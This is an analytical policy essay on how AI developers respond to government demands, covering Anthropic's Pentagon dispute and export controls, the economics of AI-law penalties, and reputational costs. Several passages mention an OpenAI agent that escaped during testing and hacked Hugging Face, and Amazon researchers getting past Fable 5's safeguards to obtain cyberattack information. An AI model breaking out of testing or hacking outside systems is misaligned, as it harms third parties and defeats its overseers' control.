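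The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory for Anthropic would come too late to keep Claude in use at the Pentagon, which said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data platform.

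### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's order came while the Pentagon case was pending. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and it offered a closely related model, Mythos 5, to a smaller group of users. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, "wherever located". According to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

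Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often sends letters like this one to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually to stop them from supplying particular customers in China. But the department had never used one so broadly. Four months earlier, a foreign engineer living in California could have signed up for any of Anthropic's public models without the company thinking about export law.

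Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* identifies two legal provisions that Lutnick relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that could help foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this regulation concerns countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, although Lutnick's restrictions applied to people from every country.

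It was also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. But people who use Fable receive only its answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department has generally regarded cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

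The government could answer that a foreign developer might ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a rival on the replies, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. *Harvard Law Review* finds the argument unconvincing because the rules do not count giving a foreign national in the United States an ordinary finished program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to something like its original code. The government had a better case about Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who worked directly with the weights, because anyone who has the weights has the technology itself.

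The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

That night, Anthropic said it was complying but thought the order was based on a misunderstanding. The government had described the supposed weakness in Fable's safeguards only verbally. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the source of the concern, and said that other companies' public models could do the same things. It also said it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. No tester had found a way around them that worked across a broad range of tasks.

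The government had reasons to be cautious, and some came from Anthropic. The company had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public because they were so good at hacking (Fortune, 2026). It considered Fable 5 safe to release because of the added safeguards. An official who took those warnings seriously and heard that the safeguards had failed could reasonably want to stop access first and examine the details later. That would justify a short emergency suspension better than a rule based on nationality, since Americans can misuse a model too.

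Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026), and that a letter of this kind did not need the review by other departments that a licence application would get. Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

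### Amazon's warning and the end of the controls

The information that alarmed the White House came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon had invested $13 billion since 2023 and planned to put in up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Its researchers tested Fable 5 and reported that they could get past some of its safeguards and obtain information useful in a cyberattack. They told Anthropic promptly. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. Lutnick sent his letter the next day.

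Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) asked why Amazon would do this to a company in which it had such a large stake. Amazon develops its own AI models, so it had something to gain from Anthropic's trouble, but probably much more to lose. Sources close to Amazon told *Fortune* that the call had been arranged beforehand, which is more consistent with an executive passing on a worry than with a plan to hurt a competitor. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised the matter, and told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". But the timing suggests the call at least affected how quickly the government acted.

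Administration officials also said Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic says it examined what it had received and found it minor. Both accounts can be true, because a company can study a warning carefully, decide it is unimportant and still seem dismissive to officials who are worried about it.

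On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and, according to Mayer Brown, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards for releasing the two models. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

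In his June 26 letter, Lutnick said appropriate safeguards were in place, but he did not describe them. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed a real weakness or persuaded officials that it was unimportant. If the company had fixed something, the order did some good despite its doubtful legal basis.

### The limits on OpenAI

OpenAI received no order that month, but it came under pressure from the request to limit GPT-5.6 and from government reviews that were officially voluntary. It went through the reviews but said the arrangement was not sustainable, much as a company might comply with an order under protest.

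OpenAI could see from Anthropic's case how quickly the Commerce Department could take a model away from the public. In July, Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The letter to Anthropic therefore gave the government influence over companies that had never received such a letter.

### Four explanations for the difference

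The simplest explanation is that Hegseth wanted a contract term, which Anthropic could lawfully refuse, while Lutnick's letter was a binding order. Anthropic's conduct after February supports this explanation. It challenged the supply chain designations in court, but it never tried to keep Claude in military systems against the Pentagon's wishes.

But this doesn't explain why Anthropic refused in February, when it was just as free to accept, or why OpenAI went along in June with something no law required. A developer that can legally refuse still has to decide whether refusing is worth the trouble.

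The two departments also set different deadlines and threatened different penalties. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to decide after months of negotiation, while Lutnick gave it no time. When a company must act immediately, obeying is usually safer, because it can switch a model back on if the order turns out to be unlawful but cannot undo an illegal export. Export law also allows prison sentences for wilful violations, which executives may fear more than lost sales.

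The amount of money at stake is a less convincing explanation. Anthropic later told Lin that the full set of measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company that cared only about avoiding losses would have signed the Pentagon's clause. Anthropic may not have believed Hegseth would carry out a threat that no American company was known to have faced, and its stand did win it some new customers. But it took a large risk for two restrictions that it had no technical means of enforcing.

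Anthropic's values explain that choice better. It told the court that dropping the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values". By signing the clause, it would have agreed in advance to uses of Claude that it thought could kill people by mistake or help the government spy on citizens. The company thought Lutnick's order was foolish, but the order only required it to withhold a product, not to help anyone do something it considered wrong.

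The June order was also closer to what Anthropic had asked for. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* notes that the company had repeatedly urged governments to create an "authority with teeth" that could block unsafe models. Defying the first serious attempt to block one would have looked absurd. Anthropic's quarrel with Lutnick was about evidence and procedure, which both sides could hope to settle by examining the safeguards together. Anthropic and Hegseth could not settle their argument this way, because although better tests might eventually have shown that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, no test could determine how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

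Values and technical judgments overlapped, however. Amodei argued against autonomous weapons partly on the engineering grounds that Claude would make mistakes.

Anthropic's chances in court don't explain the difference very well, because it had a serious legal argument both times. It sued over the Pentagon's designations within a week of receiving notice, but it did not sue over the export order. Others did, including a customer, Legion Legaltech, which sued on June 23 and says the government had no authority to restrict access to the models.

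Anthropic had good reasons to let someone else challenge the export controls in court. The export control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, so Anthropic could not have used several of the arguments that had persuaded Lin. The D.C. Circuit had recently shown that it was reluctant to interfere with a national security decision. A lawsuit might not have ended the controls any sooner, either. Lin had taken 17 days to grant the March injunction, and Lutnick lifted all the controls 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic also still hoped to work with the government on Mythos, and suing a second department would have made that harder.

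Legal advice therefore probably affected how Anthropic resisted more than whether it did. Anthropic refused Hegseth's clause because of its values, but it obeyed the order in Lutnick's letter, which it thought mistaken, because the letter had legal force.

Nobody knows what Anthropic would do if a binding order conflicted with its values, because neither department put it in that position. Hegseth could have done so by using the Defense Production Act to turn the contract term into a mandate, though Anthropic could have argued in court that the Act does not let the government rewrite a supplier's terms. Even then, the company would have had little to disobey at first, because the military already had Claude on its systems and could have ignored the two restrictions without Anthropic's help. Anthropic would have faced a harder decision when the department asked for the next model.

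## Are legal penalties large enough to stop a developer from refusing?

Anthropic may have obeyed the Commerce Department partly because executives can go to prison for breaking export law. The penalties in the AI laws of the EU, California and New York are mainly fines, which a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year might prefer to pay.

### Becker's model of deterrence

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as an economic choice. People break a rule if they expect to gain more from doing so than they expect to lose through punishment. For a company that only counts money, this gives a simple test. It complies when

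C < p × F + L

C is the cost of compliance, including any revenue the company loses by delaying or limiting a product. F is the size of the penalty, and p is the chance that the company will pay it. For that to happen, an authority has to discover the breach, decide to act, prove its case and collect the money. L is whatever else the company expects to lose by refusing, such as legal fees and customers.

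Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $100 billion, obeying a mandate would cost it $200 million, and L is zero. The EU can fine it up to 3% of its revenue, or $3 billion, for breaking the rules on general-purpose AI models. The company should therefore comply if it thinks its chance of paying the full fine is above 6.7% ($200 million divided by $3 billion). A single $1 million penalty, about five minutes of revenue, would not change its decision even if it were certain to pay, because it would still save $199 million by refusing.

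A real EU fine would probably be well below the maximum, since the Commission must keep fines proportionate to the breach. If the company expected any fine to be $300 million, it would comply only if it thought the chance of being fined was above 67%. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, imposed on X in December 2025, was €120 million, although that law allows fines of up to 6% of turnover.

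Delay also weakens a fine. If the developer can earn 10% a year on its money, a $3 billion fine paid in six years costs it the equivalent of $1.7 billion today. The chance of punishment then has to exceed about 12%, instead of 6.7%, for the fine to deter refusal.

### Maximum fines in the EU, California and New York

Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum EU fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, this applies to companies that intentionally or negligently break the rules for models, withhold or falsify information, deny access for an evaluation, or ignore a measure the Commission has requested. Because the maximum is the same for each violation, a developer that refuses to hand over its safety documents risks as large a fine as one whose documents reveal a breach. *How Much Power Does the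 EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 has no such limit.

The EU can also penalize some companies for each day they fail to obey an order or submit to an investigation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added *Article 75c* to the AI Act, which sets the maximum daily penalty at 5% of average daily turnover. In the example, this comes to $13.7 million a day, so after 15 days refusing would cost more than complying.

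These daily payments apply to AI systems (finished products such as chatbots), not to the separate duties on the models inside them. The AI Office supervises a system directly if the same company developed the system and its model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). ChatGPT presumably qualifies because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. But OpenAI's duty to assess the risks of the underlying model still falls under Article 101.

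American state penalties are much smaller. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large frontier developer can be penalized if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act covers the same four violations from January 1, 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

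| Law | Maximum penalty | When it exceeds the $200 million cost of complying |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At a 6.7% chance of the full fine |
| EU AI Act, some AI systems | 5% of average daily turnover per day | After 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | After 200 violations |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | At the 68th violation |

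The last three rows assume that the company is certain to pay the maximum. The two state results also depend on whether a court counts a year-long failure as one violation or 365, and both penalty sections are unclear on this. If each day counted separately, a year of refusal could cost $365 million in California and almost $1.1 billion in New York. The company would then comply if it thought the chance of paying was above 55% in California or 18% in New York. A judge might well reject daily counting, because legislators who want daily penalties usually write them into the law.

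A $1 million penalty may be enough to stop a developer from refusing some of SB 53's duties. Reporting an incident or publishing a safety framework can cost far less than $200 million. Keeping a promise in that framework can cost much more than publishing it, especially if the developer has to hold back a new model until its safeguards are ready. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project was about such a promise.

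Legislators in both states considered larger penalties. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, those fines could have reached $100 million and $300 million. Analysts at the California State Assembly note that SB 53 started with a maximum of $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million, bringing them closer to California's.

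There is a case for smaller penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before writing stricter policies. The law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the results. A developer facing a huge fine for breaking its own framework would have a strong reason to promise very little in it.

### Prices and sanctions

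In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which is a payment for doing something permitted, such as parking, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. Officials who set a price accept that anyone who pays may carry on, while officials who impose a sanction want the conduct to stop.

Cooter recommended prices when officials can measure the harm an activity does but don't know how much of the activity to allow. He recommended sanctions when they know what conduct they want but can't measure the harm accurately. Sanctions seem the better choice for frontier AI, because nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a slightly higher risk of catastrophe in dollars. But officials don't always know what conduct to require, which is one reason SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks.

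To deter an amoral calculator, a sanction has to make breaking the law much more expensive than complying. SB 53 forbids a developer to violate its own framework, but in the example the penalty for doing so is half a percent of the cost of compliance. An amoral calculator would treat that penalty as the price of a violation, whatever the legislature intended.

A political citizen might obey a rule even when the penalty is small, because the law has declared the conduct wrong. But a small fine can weaken this sense of duty. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Late arrivals increased and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. However, parents are a poor guide to how a company with a large legal department will behave.

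### Directors and deliberate lawbreaking

The law and economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1982 that managers should break some economic regulations when doing so is profitable. In their view, the penalty measures the harm a breach does to society, so a company that pays it has met its obligation.

Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, have held that directors may not knowingly cause a company to break the law, even if they believe it will make money. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company where a mine explosion had killed 29 people, a judge wrote that Delaware law "does not charter law breakers". Directors who knowingly approve a breach may have to pay damages themselves, and Delaware does not allow a company's charter to excuse them.

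The threat of personal lawsuits against board members can deter a breach even when the company could easily afford the penalty. A $1 million penalty is only 0.001% of revenue for a developer that brings in $100 billion, but each board member would still have a strong reason to avoid being sued.

But the rule depends on what the directors knew. If lawyers advised OpenAI's board that the AI Act did not cover an agent that escaped during testing, the directors would probably be safe even if a court later disagreed. Delaware law therefore discourages open defiance and covert evasion more than it discourages narrow readings of the rules. Shareholders also have to bring the case, and Pollman found that they often have little reason to. In the Massey case, the judge criticised the directors but declined to block a takeover that would transfer the shareholders' claims to the buyer.

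### Orders, recalls and contempt of court

A company can pay a fine and keep selling its product, but an order can take the product off the market. If the developer in the example earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would lose about $55 million in sales each day it could not operate there. After four days, the lost sales would exceed the $200 million it saved by refusing. Its lost profit would be somewhat smaller, since it would also need less compute.

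The AI Office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As Christoph explains, this is the most extreme use of its power to require corrective measures. Ignoring the request is another ground for a fine under Article 101, but a developer that kept selling the model would not automatically lose access to the market. The Commission might need help from national authorities or courts to block that access. Brazil's Supreme Court acted more directly when it ordered internet providers to block X.

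A recall also works poorly on a model whose weights are public, because the developer cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

In the United States, disobeying a judge's injunction is contempt of court. A federal judge can fine the company for every day it refuses and keep raising the fine until it obeys, so the company can't calculate the total in advance. The judge can also jail people who deliberately defy the order.

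Even very rich companies take contempt seriously. A federal judge ordered Apple to let app makers direct customers to payment pages outside the App Store. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27% on the resulting purchases. In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt and asked prosecutors to consider criminal charges against the company and one of its executives. Apple changed its App Store rules in the US within days but continued to dispute the ruling.

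An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, preserved in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), explicitly let the attorney general seek injunctions as well as fines of up to $30 million. The current section on violations mentions only fines, as does the one in California's SB 53. Both states have general laws that let their attorneys general ask a judge to stop unlawful business practices, but a developer would probably argue that the AI laws provide only for fines. Florida does not face this problem in its case against OpenAI because it sued under a general consumer law.

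### Can regulators carry a penalty through?

The AI Office has few staff for supervising the world's largest AI companies. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies the following month, so it had little more than one safety specialist for each. The think tank Pour Demain recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

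The AI Office has help finding breaches. It can require developers to hand over their records, and it can call on a panel of 60 outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model. An employee who reports internal test results could raise the chance of punishment more than several extra inspectors would.

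According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Until then, the chance of a penalty for those models is close to zero.

The AI Office also prefers to talk before it punishes. Mätzler calls its approach before August 2026 "very cooperative". Talks can fix a problem faster than a lawsuit, and the Commission can make a developer's promises legally binding. But a developer that expects endless discussion will think a fine is unlikely. Christoph suggests looking at the quality of the commitments from these talks, since developers would take vague ones as a sign that the AI Office wants to avoid a confrontation.

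The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act partly supports both views. It opened a case against X within months of gaining its powers, and Christoph says platforms began to take compliance more seriously when they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. But it issued no fines in the first year, and it fined X two years after opening the case.

Developers are unlikely to escape penalties by waiting for a deadline to pass. Under Article 75c, the AI Office has five years to act after a breach ends and another five to enforce its decision. Rijo reports that a draft regulation published in October 2026 would restart the first period after any of six investigative steps, up to a total of ten years. The Commission planned to adopt it by the end of the year. A separate procedural regulation on fines for models took effect on August 10. According to the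 Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers time limits, companies' access to the evidence and their right to answer preliminary findings.

Lawsuits can delay a fine for much longer. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court did not uphold the fine until September 2024. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 and lost the main part of that case 15 years later. But a developer that challenges an AI Act fine takes a risk, because the court can increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

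The Google case also shows why an order can matter more than a fine. The Commission gave the company 90 days to end the conduct or face daily penalties. Google changed how it displayed shopping results that September, seven years before it lost its final appeal.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI hack, which Senator Wiener called a mistake. The law generally counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. A larger penalty would not have helped, because OpenAI had broken no reporting rule. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and improve its ability to check what companies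 report. Otherwise, the attorney general may have to rely largely on a developer's own account to judge whether it kept its promises.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining persuasion with punishment by arranging a regulator's options in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base because the regulator uses it most often. Warnings, civil fines and criminal prosecution are above it, and the power to suspend or revoke a company's licence is at the top. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if a company refuses to cooperate and moves back down once it cooperates.

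This approach suits all three company types that Kagan and Scholz described, so the regulator does not need to know in advance which type it is dealing with.

A regulator can persuade a developer that cares only about profit only if the developer thinks the regulator might use its most severe penalty. If the developer believes the AI Office would never withdraw a popular model from the European market, the worst outcome it expects is a fine. If it also expects that fine to be small and many years away, it has little reason to concede anything during talks.

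The AI Office has a fairly complete set of escalating enforcement steps on paper, from informal dialogue through information requests, evaluations and fines to a recall. A developer may doubt the threat of a recall, because the Office hasn't yet ordered one and withdrawing a model would hurt the European businesses that depend on it. A narrower restriction, such as a ban on new customers or on one dangerous feature, would be easier to defend and so more believable. Italy's privacy regulator showed with its 2023 order against ChatGPT that a European authority will take a popular chatbot offline.

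SB 53 penalizes a developer for refusing to comply but provides almost no harsher penalty if it keeps refusing. A developer that ignores a $1 million penalty faces another $1 million penalty, unless the attorney general can persuade a judge to issue an injunction under a different law.

The US Commerce Department started with its harshest sanction in its June order to Anthropic. This also gave other developers a reason to cooperate, as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect once a regulator has shown that it will carry out its threat. But officials had skipped the steps at which Anthropic could have shown them its evidence, so they risked shutting down a safe model by mistake.

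Moving up one step at a time carries the opposite risk. Frontier developers often replace their models within months, while a formal case can take years. By the time a regulator is ready to order a recall, the developer may have replaced the model with a more powerful one.

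## Do customers, investors, staff and politicians punish refusal?

A developer that refuses to comply may lose customers, investors and employees even if it never pays a fine, and officials may find other ways to hurt it. In Becker's model these losses are part of L, which was set at zero in the example of the $200 million mandate. Whether zero is realistic depends largely on whom the mandate protects.

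### Reputational penalties in other industries

Economists usually estimate the cost of a damaged reputation from share prices. They compare a company's return around the day bad news comes out with the return they would expect given how the whole market moved, and call the difference an abnormal return. If a share that normally moves with the market falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2%. They then subtract the fines and compensation the company must pay from the resulting loss in its market value. The remainder is the reputational penalty, the value a company loses because others will deal with it on worse terms.

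Polluters seem to suffer almost no reputational penalty. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties would explain. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first report of an allegation cut a company's value by an average of 1.69% over two days. In the 148 cases with data on fines, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's value and the share price loss averaged 0.62%, which left no loss to attribute to reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the result and found no significant reputational penalty in newer data.

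Companies that falsify their accounts fare much worse. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for this between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. A company worth $1 billion would lose $380 million. About $93 million of that would come from investors correcting a price that false figures had inflated, $33 million from expected legal penalties, and $253 million from lost reputation, more than seven times the legal penalties.

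*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) compared both kinds of harm within one country. Between 2001 and 2011, British financial regulators normally announced a case only when it was over, together with the penalty, so investors learned everything at once. The study began with 341 cases and kept 40, after dropping any that involved individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked early or coincided with other news.

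In 26 of these cases the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable financial products. These companies' shares fell by an abnormal 2.62% over three days. Fines and compensation accounted for only 0.31 percentage points, leaving a reputational loss of 2.31%. In the other 14 cases the harm fell on outsiders, often because the company had weak controls on money laundering or had failed to report transactions. Those companies' shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%, although their fines were larger relative to the companies' value.

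Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a penalty, since the margin of error is wide enough to include a loss of about 2%. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and it matches the American results. Customers leave a bank that has cheated them, or demand better terms, because it may cheat them again. Letting criminals launder money may do more damage to society, but it gives depositors no reason to expect worse service.

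### Rules that protect outsiders

Most safety rules for frontier AI protect third parties. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, and few of the victims would have chosen to do business with the developer. If investors treat a breach of such a rule as they treat pollution, L is close to zero and the law has to provide nearly all the deterrence. A VoxEU column on the British study concludes that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is hard to reconcile with this advice.

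By contrast, breaking a rule that protects customers could cost a developer far more than complying. If a developer worth $1 trillion misused its customers' data and lost 2.31% of its value, it would lose $23 billion, more than a hundred times the $200 million cost of complying in the earlier example. Armour and colleagues found that large companies lose proportionally less, but even a tenth of that loss would be enough to deter the breach. The American study of false accounts also found larger reputational losses at companies that depend more on implicit contracts, understandings that no written agreement fully enforces. AI customers rely on many of these, since they can't inspect a model's training or see what the developer does with their prompts.

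The line between customers and outsiders is also less clear in AI than in banking. After OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, companies that used OpenAI's agents had reason to worry about their own networks. An accident can therefore frighten customers even if it harms only outsiders. A late incident report or a vague safety framework probably wouldn't frighten them, yet these are the breaches that SB 53 is most likely to uncover.

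### What Anthropic lost

These studies can't predict what happened to Anthropic after it rejected the Pentagon's contract terms in February 2026, because the company hadn't broken a rule. It also had no publicly traded shares, so nobody can calculate an abnormal return. The evidence comes from contracts, court papers and revenue.

Anthropic's executives told the court in March that the Pentagon's blacklisting could cost the company billions in sales and harm its reputation (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*).

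| Business affected | What the executives reported |
|---|---|
| Defense Department contracts | Expected loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue |
| All public sector work | More than $500 million in expected annual recurring revenue at risk if defence contractors left |
| A partner serving the US Food and Drug Administration | Switched to a rival model, ending expected revenue of more than $100 million |
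| Financial institutions | Disruption to negotiations worth about $180 million |
| One financial technology company | Cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million |

The executives also reported that a $15 million contract was on hold. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company to express "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it.

Anthropic was trying to persuade a judge that it needed urgent protection, so it had reason to present the damage as severe, and most of the large figures were forecasts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in August that its March injunction had limited the immediate effects, and described the loss of billions in revenue as something Anthropic feared. But the government did not dispute that defence contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude and that many were looking to stop. Judge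 Lin could rule on the free speech claim without calculating Anthropic's losses, because she only had to decide whether the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking out.

In a public statement on March 5, Amodei gave customers a calmer account than the court papers did, saying that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. Both accounts could be true if customers overestimated what the designation meant, as Hegseth's sweeping announcement had encouraged them to do. The difference also shows that a company's estimate of its own losses can vary with its audience.

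Anthropic warned investors again in the autumn. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026) quotes its prospectus as saying the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. A company selling shares has good reason to list every risk it can think of, since investors may sue over one it left out. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that such warnings are routine, particularly among government contractors.

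The worried customers were afraid of what the government might do to companies that worked with Anthropic, and few seem to have objected to the refusal itself. If Hegseth had let the contract end, Anthropic would have lost its Pentagon revenue, but a bank or a software company would have had little reason to hesitate to work with it. Most of the commercial cost therefore came from the government's punishment rather than from disapproval of Anthropic's position.

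### Downloads, revenue and the share offering

Consumers moved towards Anthropic. According to LightSource, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on February 28, the day after Trump's ban. TechCrunch reported figures from the research company Sensor Tower showing that Claude's US downloads were 51% higher that day than the day before, while people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the usual rate. OpenAI had just announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, so some of the people who uninstalled ChatGPT were punishing a company for accepting the government's terms.

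Anthropic said in the same period that its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. The dispute can explain only part of that increase, because the company had advertised during the Super Bowl in early February and its coding assistant, Claude Code, was already growing quickly. A free download earns Anthropic nothing unless the user later pays, and the company makes most of its money from businesses and software developers.

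The growth of Anthropic's total revenue did not obviously change after the refusal. Anthropic said its annualised revenue (current sales projected over a full year) was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14 billion in mid-February, before the refusal, which is growth of 56% in six weeks. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* puts the figure at $47 billion by the beginning of June, which works out at about 62% every six weeks. The numbers are rounded and the dates approximate, so the small difference between the two growth rates means little.

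Total revenue could easily hide a loss, however. The $500 million in public sector revenue that Anthropic's executives worried about losing was equal to about 1% of its annualised revenue by June. The company was also short of compute, so it could give a departing customer's share to someone else and lose less than the contract was worth. To isolate the effect of the refusal, a researcher would have to compare customers that depended on Pentagon contracts with similar ones that did not, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to do this.

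Anthropic's results worsened later in the year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, but *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth had slowed and the company was losing money again. The dispute is a poor explanation for the loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change from a $974 million operating profit in the previous quarter to the cost of renting extra computing capacity at short notice. Anthropic would have had little need for that capacity if its customers had been leaving.

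One investor, the venture capital firm 1789 Capital, abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars over the dispute. But the firm is associated with Donald Trump Jr., so its decision is weak evidence of what other investors thought. Anthropic easily replaced the money, raising $65 billion in May at a valuation of about $965 billion, up from $380 billion in a funding round two weeks before the refusal. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* notes that Anthropic had by then overtaken OpenAI in value. Investors evidently did not think that refusing the Pentagon had ruined the company, though they might have paid more without the dispute.

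Anthropic went public on November 19, two months after the D.C. Circuit had upheld one of the designations. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the price rose 17% on the first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. According to *Fortune*, the shares fell below $83 within a week and were about 45% above that price by December 4. Economists can now measure how investors react to further rulings in the case, but they may not learn much, because swings of that size would hide an effect of 1% or 2%.

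### Employees

Employees deal with a company by selling it their labour, and AI researchers can change jobs more easily than most. Many also care about harm to outsiders. A developer that ignores a safety rule may therefore have trouble with its staff even if its customers and shareholders don't mind.

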